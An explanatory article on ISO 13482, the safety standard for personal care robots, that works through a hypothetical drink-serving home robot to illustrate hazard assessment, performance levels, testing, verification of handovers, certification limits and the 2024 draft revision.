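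Two technical reports explain how to apply the standard and add no requirements. ISO/TR 23482-1 describes test methods (ISO, 2020), and ISO/TR 23482-2 provides guidelines and worked examples (ISO, 2019).

### Three types of robot

The standard defines a personal care robot as one whose actions directly improve people's quality of life, excluding medical uses. It focuses on three types.

| Type | What it does | Example |
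|---|---|---|
| Mobile servant robot | Travels around and serves people, by handling objects or exchanging information | The servant robot |
| Physical assistant robot | Supports or strengthens the user's own movements | An exoskeleton for a healthy person, or a powered walking aid |
| Person carrier robot | Takes people to a destination | A self-balancing personal vehicle |

The 2014 edition excludes industrial robots, medical devices, toys, military and police robots, and robots that fly, travel on water or move faster than 20 km/h.

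A robot's category depends on its intended use, not on how it is built. In one of ISO's examples, an exoskeleton that compensates for a patient's disability is a medical robot, but the same exoskeleton is a physical assistant robot when a nurse wears it to lift the patient. A robot that serves drinks and dispenses medication to a patient belongs to two categories, and its manufacturer should consider the standards for both. This is another reason to leave medicines out of the servant robot's tasks.

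### Design first, then safeguards, then instructions

For each hazard, the standard lists measures in the usual order for machine safety, starting with safe design, then safeguards, then information for users. The designer then estimates the remaining risk and repeats the process until that risk is acceptable. ISO leaves the manufacturer to decide what is acceptable, in line with society's current values.

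The first worked example in the 2019 guidelines describes a robot nearly identical to the servant robot. It serves drinks to elderly people at home. It has four wheels, one arm and a top speed of 1 m/s, is 1.5 m tall and weighs 150 kg.

A rough calculation shows why weight and speed come first. If a robot runs into a 60 kg owner and the two move on together, their shared speed is the robot's speed before impact times its share of their total mass. The capture-point formula used for humanoid robots, applied to the owner with her centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, then gives the distance she must step to stay upright.

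| Robot | Speed after the collision | Step needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kg at 1 m/s | 0.71 m/s | 22 cm |
| 30 kg at 1 m/s | 0.33 m/s | 10 cm |
| 150 kg at 0.25 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 5 cm |

A frail person may not manage a quick step of 22 cm, but she can absorb 5 cm without lifting a foot. Reducing the robot's weight also makes it tip over more easily when it stretches out its arm, so the designer has to check each measure for new hazards.

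### Missing limits for pain and injury

ISO warned in the 2014 edition that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data yet existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury. Designers could measure the force of an impact, but they had no agreed limit to compare it with.

ISO/TS 15066, published two years after ISO 13482, gives contact limits for industrial robots, but these limits are for workers. A manufacturer that takes values from another source must show that they suit its own robot and users. ISO 13482 applies the same caution to ISO 13855, which assumes that people approach a machine at 1.6 m/s. Most elderly people walk more slowly than that, but a visiting child may run at twice that speed.

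ISO's test methods include a collision test with pass/fail criteria, but the criteria are only guidelines. Better limits for frail people are hard to get because researchers cannot ethically test how much force breaks an old person's hip. In the table above, bruising also appears to be a smaller problem than falling.

### Safety functions and their required performance level

Much of the standard's technical content comes from machine safety. Clause 6 covers the control system's safety functions and uses the performance levels of ISO 13849, or the corresponding safety integrity levels (SILs).

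Most of these functions are familiar from factory machines, including stopping, limiting speed and force, and detecting people and obstacles. A mobile robot also needs to detect dangerous ground, such as a step, and may need stability control. Another function, singularity protection, prevents an almost straight arm from making sudden fast movements. Suppose the servant robot's upper arm and forearm are each 0.4 m long, and the hand moves straight back towards the shoulder at 0.1 m/s. The elbow joint turns at about 20° per second when it is bent by 90°, but has to turn at about 330° per second when it is bent by only 5°. At that speed, the elbow could strike someone standing beside the robot even though the hand moves slowly.

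The standard also defines a set of spaces around the robot:

- The maximum space is everything the robot, its arm and its load could reach, which for the servant robot means every room it can enter.
- The restricted space is the part it may use. Floor markers or limits in its map could exclude the bathroom.
- The monitored space is what its sensors cover.
- In the safeguarded space, a person's presence triggers a safety function, such as slowing down.
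- In the protective stop space, it triggers a stop.

These spaces can change with the robot's speed. With the allowances used earlier, the servant robot's protective stop space extends 1.51 m ahead at top speed and 0.60 m at 0.25 m/s. Industrial robots have traditionally relied on stopping, but ISO points out that a personal care robot can also stay safe by slowing down or steering around people. These options matter for a robot that has to come within arm's length of people to do its job.

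The 2014 edition recommends performance levels for each robot type, with separate levels for high-risk and low-risk versions. ISO's example robot counts as high-risk because it has an arm and is neither small nor light. The recommendations are only a guide, and the manufacturer has to determine the required level from its own risk assessment. If that level is lower than the recommended one, the manufacturer must document good reasons.

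The risk graph in ISO 13849 turns the three judgements described earlier, about injury, exposure and escape, into a required PL.

| Possible injury and exposure | The person can avoid it | The person can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or short exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare or short exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

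For the servant robot, an assessor might reach these results:

| Safety function | Judgement | Required PL |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | A fall can be fatal, the owner is nearby all day, and she cannot step aside in time | e |
| Stop before the stairs | A falling robot could kill, but someone is seldom on the stairs below | d |
| Force limit of the gripper | It may bruise a finger at any handover, but she can pull her hand away | b |

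The two-channel protective stop described earlier reaches only PL d unless the robot also tests its brakes every morning. The manufacturer might prefer to argue that the owner can step aside at 0.25 m/s, which would reduce the requirement to PL d. But if software enforces the lower speed, a failure of that software brings the original risk back, so the speed limit would need a high PL. Gearing that makes a higher speed impossible avoids this problem, but the robot would then take 40 s instead of 10 s to travel a 10 m corridor.

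### Wrong decisions and navigation errors

Two clauses address hazards that barely exist in a machine tool. Clause 5.12 covers incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, and clause 5.16 covers errors in localisation and navigation.

Clause 5.12 requires the manufacturer to design the robot so that its wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. The manufacturer can make such decisions rarer or their consequences less serious. The hazard identification rules also require the manufacturer to consider how uncertain the robot's decisions are and what could happen if they are wrong. ISO makes the manufacturer fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, and users are not responsible for harm from the robot's decisions as long as they use it as intended.

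*Robots & Risk*, a consultancy publication, gives two example rules for a person carrier. The robot should check that its passenger is properly seated before moving, and stop only where the passenger can get off safely. A program can check both conditions. A similar rule for the servant robot might be never to let go of a cup until the owner is holding it.

The clause is much harder to verify when the decision depends on recognising something. The chapter on the reliability of autonomous decisions in ISO's report fills only about a page, and its only specific test is for object identification. The tests of a mobile robot's stability while travelling take up about a dozen pages.

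Suppose the servant robot fetches ten drinks a day and could confuse a water bottle with a bottle of drain cleaner. By the zero-failure rule, 300 correct identifications in a row show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than once in 100 attempts, which would still allow a mistake every ten days. Showing fewer than one mistake in 100,000 attempts would take 300,000 trials, and the result would hold only for the bottles and lighting in the test. It is better to change the task so that the robot picks up only cups with a printed marker and refuses any object whose marker it cannot read. A recognition failure then usually just delays the drink.

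Clause 5.16 matters whenever a safety measure depends on the robot's estimate of its location. If the robot's heading estimate is off by 2°, it will be 35 cm off course after 10 m, which is enough to miss a doorway or drive onto the edge of a staircase. If it slows down only at doorways marked on its map, the same error can make it slow down in the wrong place. Designers can reduce this dependence with sensors that detect the hazard directly, such as a downward-facing sensor that detects the edge of a step.

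### From hazard list to test

Annex A lists typical hazards, which the designer can use as a starting point. The list is not complete, so the standard also requires the designer to identify the hazards of each design. The table shows how the three steps apply to five of the servant robot's hazards.

| Hazard | Safer design | Safeguard | Information for users | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base runs into the owner | Lighter and slower base | Protective stop | Keep the sensor window clean | Stopping distance, also on a slippery floor |
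| The robot fetches drain cleaner | It handles only marked cups | It refuses unreadable markers | Never put a marker on anything else | Object identification |
| It loses its position near the stairs | Stair gate | Sensor that detects the edge | Keep the gate shut | Navigation, and stopping before a drop |
| The owner does not notice it behind her | Routes that approach from the front | Light and sound signals | Introduce visitors to the robot | Trial with typical users |
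| A child touches the charging contacts | Recessed contacts | Power only while the robot is docked | Keep the dock dry | Test finger and voltmeter |

The last test uses a precise, established method to check whether a person could touch live parts. The tester pushes a jointed artificial finger into every opening with a force of up to 1 N. If it doesn't fit, the tester pushes with the finger held straight and a force of 20 N. There is a smaller finger for homes with children. The tester measures the voltage on every part the finger can reach, both on a new robot and on one that has been through a lifetime of use, because worn cables and broken covers can expose live parts.

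Nobody can test perception with an artificial finger, because engineers have no equivalent object that represents everything a camera might see.

ISO's normal test floor has a coefficient of friction between 0.75 and 1.0. The servant robot needs only about 0.2 to brake at 2 m/s², so it would stop well on this floor. On a wet kitchen floor with a coefficient of 0.1, it could brake only half as hard, so it also needs the separate test for slippery surfaces.

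Slopes similarly increase the protective distance. In ISO's worked example, the robot's home has no steps and no slopes of 5° or more. When the servant robot descends a slope just below that limit, gravity reduces its braking deceleration from 2 to about 1.15 m/s². Its stopping distance grows from 0.35 m to 0.54 m, and the protective distance at top speed grows from 1.51 m to about 2.3 m. A manufacturer whose instructions allow ramps must set the protective distance to account for them.

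The worked example also excludes sharp, burning and very hot objects. This simplifies the risk assessment but leaves the manufacturer of a tea-serving robot without an example to follow. The manufacturer must either set a maximum temperature for the drinks or assess scalding as a separate hazard.

ISO advises caution with all these test methods. When the report came out, few people had tried them, and too few laboratories could run them to hold formal round-robin tests, in which several laboratories test the same product and compare results. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same instructions and get different results for the same robot.

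### The BERT2 handover robot

A hazard list can easily miss timing errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and safety, recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding them. Engineers take each command the robot can issue and ask what happens if it is missing, unsafe in the situation, too early, too late, out of order, or applied for the wrong length of time. They then look for causes, such as delayed sensor data.

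When a robot hands its owner a cup of hot tea, the command "open the gripper" involves several hazards. If the robot never opens its gripper, the owner may pull on the cup and lose her balance. If it opens before she has a firm grip, the tea spills in her lap. If it relies on a pressure reading that is half a second old, she may already have let go.

Researchers in Bristol studied handovers with BERT2, a humanoid upper body that passes parts, such as table legs, to a person. Before it lets go, BERT2 checks whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on the object.

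In *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues tested a robot's control code against requirements drawn partly from ISO 13482. They borrowed their method from microchip verification. One program generates tests, another runs them on the real control code with a simulated robot and person, and automatic checkers flag violations. A fourth part records what the tests have covered, so engineers can aim new tests at the gaps.

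This approach runs the code that will control the robot, so it can uncover programming errors that a simplified model leaves out. The coverage record also shows which behaviour the tests have never triggered. However, the simulated people in these tests behave only as programmed.

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) checked a model of a handover between a person and a robot with a model checker, tested the code in simulation, and ran experiments with people and the real robot. When the results disagreed, they looked for the reason, corrected the models or the requirements, and repeated the work until the results were consistent.

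Each method can reveal problems that the other two are likely to miss, as a handover by the servant robot illustrates.

| Method | What it adds | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Covers every order of events in the model | The owner lets go between the last pressure reading and the command to open the gripper |
| Simulation | Runs the actual code with realistic movement | The arm reaches the right position, but the elbow blocks the camera's view of her face |
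| Experiment | Includes real sensors and real people | She looks at the television while she takes the cup, so the robot refuses to let go |

The experiment can also reveal wrong numbers in the other two. If engineers assumed that the robot recognises the owner's gaze 99% of the time and the real figure is 80%, a successful handover is much less likely than the model predicted. However, a rare sequence of events may never occur in a few dozen experiments, while a model checker finds it in seconds.

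Agreement between the three methods is therefore better evidence than any one of them provides, but it does not amount to three independent proofs, because the same engineers may base the model and the simulation on the same assumptions about how people behave. If nobody considers that the owner's hand may tremble, the model and the simulation will agree and both be wrong. The experiment would reveal the error only if someone whose hands tremble took part.

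ISO 13482 doesn't require this combination, but using it would be a sensible way to fill the gap in clause 5.12, at least for a short, well-defined interaction like a handover.

### Unclear categories, psychological harm and learning

A common criticism is that manufacturers cannot easily tell which rules apply. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the regulatory oversight of domestic robot assistants as unclear. It lists ISO 13482 among the relevant standards but reports very little regulation designed for autonomous robots in the home.

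The 2019 guidelines partly address this criticism with their rule about intended use, and they advise manufacturers to consult a qualified third party in doubtful cases. But the rule also gives manufacturers an incentive to describe a product in the most convenient way. For example, a robot that reminds a person with dementia to drink could count as a servant or as part of the person's treatment, and its hardware doesn't determine which.

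*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that ISO 13482 deals with safety hazards but not ethical ones. The British standard BS 8611 covers 20 ethical hazards, including deception, loss of trust, addiction and loss of privacy. BSI, which publishes both standards in Britain, also tells consumers that ISO 13482 leaves out ethical issues.

A separate standard seems reasonable for subjects like deception, which no test rig can measure. It is less convincing for fear and stress, because an owner frightened by the robot may step backwards and fall. ISO 13482 does include hazards due to stress, and its draft second edition has a separate clause on mental stress. How much these provisions help will depend on whether manufacturers test with anxious or confused people as well as confident volunteers.

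The standard's most serious weakness is its treatment of learning. ISO explained in 2019 that personal care robots still had little autonomy and were often limited to simple decisions. It expected more complex decisions in future and thought that the clause on them would probably grow. Robots with trained planners have since arrived, but the clause still takes up only about a page in the 2024 draft.

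Supporters of the standard can reply that clause 5.12 applies to any wrong decision, whether from written rules or a neural network. This is a strength where a simple safeguard, such as the protective stop, limits the consequences. The reply is much weaker for decisions without such a safeguard. For those, the documents described earlier, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469, are more useful.

Under the 2019 guidelines, anyone who changes the software beyond the manufacturer's specified limits must carry out a new risk assessment. This clearly applies to someone who teaches the servant robot to dispense medicine. It is less clear whether it applies to someone who retrains the planner, since the robot may then approach people differently while staying within every written limit.

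### What a certificate covers

ISO writes standards but does not certify products. A manufacturer can ask an independent certification body to examine its robot against ISO 13482. According to ZDNet Korea, A3's Carole Franklin said that standards are not laws, but that companies have to follow them if customers or regulators demand certification.

A certificate means that the certification body examined a particular model for a stated use, within stated limits, and found that it met the requirements. The technical reports show how much this finding depends on the manufacturer, who defines the intended use, performs the risk assessment, decides which risks are acceptable and selects the tests. A competent assessor can question all of these decisions, but the result still applies only to the conditions those decisions describe.

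ISO points out that identical robots can have different risks in different surroundings or with different users. A certificate for a hotel robot that brings drinks to healthy guests would therefore be little evidence that the same robot is safe in a frail person's flat.

An ISO 13482 certificate does not include a measured accident rate. Passing an object identification test, for example, shows only that the robot recognised the objects in the test. One of the first certified products was Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair. It has very little autonomy, so its certificate covers most of what could go wrong with it. A servant robot with a trained planner could be certified to the same standard, but its certificate would cover far less of what could go wrong.

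A buyer should ask which edition, robot type, intended users and software version the certificate covers. The safety functions and their performance levels should be in the supporting documents.

### The second edition

ISO last confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020 and has since marked it for revision. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it in the approval phase, and there is no sign that ISO had published the new edition by early October 2026. The 2014 edition therefore still appears to be in force. The final text may differ from the 2024 draft described here.

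| Subject | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Personal care robots, mainly three types | Service robots for personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or wearable |
| Person carriers | Included | Removed |
| Pets and property | Included where appropriate | Scope limited mainly to human safety |
| Performance of safety functions | Recommended levels for typical robots | Requirements in a mandatory annex |
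| Cyber security and data privacy | No separate clause | New clause |
| Use of lifts, and moving a robot in an emergency | No separate clauses | New clauses |

The draft's wider scope helps a manufacturer that sells the same robot to families and hotels. But removing person carriers leaves a gap, because the draft has no requirements for transporting people. The draft also excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards already cover. Robots that balance actively in workplaces will have their own standard, ISO 25785-1.

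The 2014 edition lets a manufacturer treat the recommended PLs as a guide and justify its own, but the draft requires it to apply Annex C, which includes the parameters for estimating risk. A separate annex gives an example of deriving a required PL or SIL from these parameters. This should make assessments more consistent, but the assessor still has to judge how likely a particular owner is to be in the robot's way.

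The clause on cyber security covers the risk that someone could make a safe robot dangerous from outside. For example, an intruder who reduces the servant robot's protective distance from 1.51 m to 0.10 m defeats the protective stop without damaging any of its parts. The draft requires measures to manage access rights and keep the robot operating stably. It links these measures with the protection of personal data, which a robot may collect by, for instance, filming its owner's bedroom.

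The clause on emergencies addresses a problem that the protective stop can create. If the servant robot stops in a doorway during a fire, its spring-closed brakes lock the wheels, and someone has to push the 150 kg robot out of the way. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.75, this takes about 1,100 N, far more than most people can manage. With the brakes released, about 30 N would be enough. A mechanical brake release that works without power would solve the problem, but the designer must then prevent accidental use.

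### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European version of the draft, an annex relates the clauses to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation sets legally binding safety goals, and a standard like ISO 13482 can supply the technical detail. As with ISO 25785-1, following the standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity only if the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show separately how its robot complies with the law.

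The regulation goes further than the 2014 edition on some of the subjects above. It requires protection against corruption of safety-related software and data, and it covers the psychological stress that interaction between people and machines can cause. Manufacturers must also provide for a log of the safety software versions installed after the machine is sold. For the servant robot, such a log would help investigators find out whether an accident happened before or after an update.

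The regulation also has stricter rules for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers must involve an independent body in assessing them. This would apply to a protective stop that kept learning from the people in the home. It is less clear whether it applies to a camera network that the manufacturer trains once and freezes before delivery. The cautious reading is to include it, because freezing the network stops its behaviour from changing but does not make it easier to verify.
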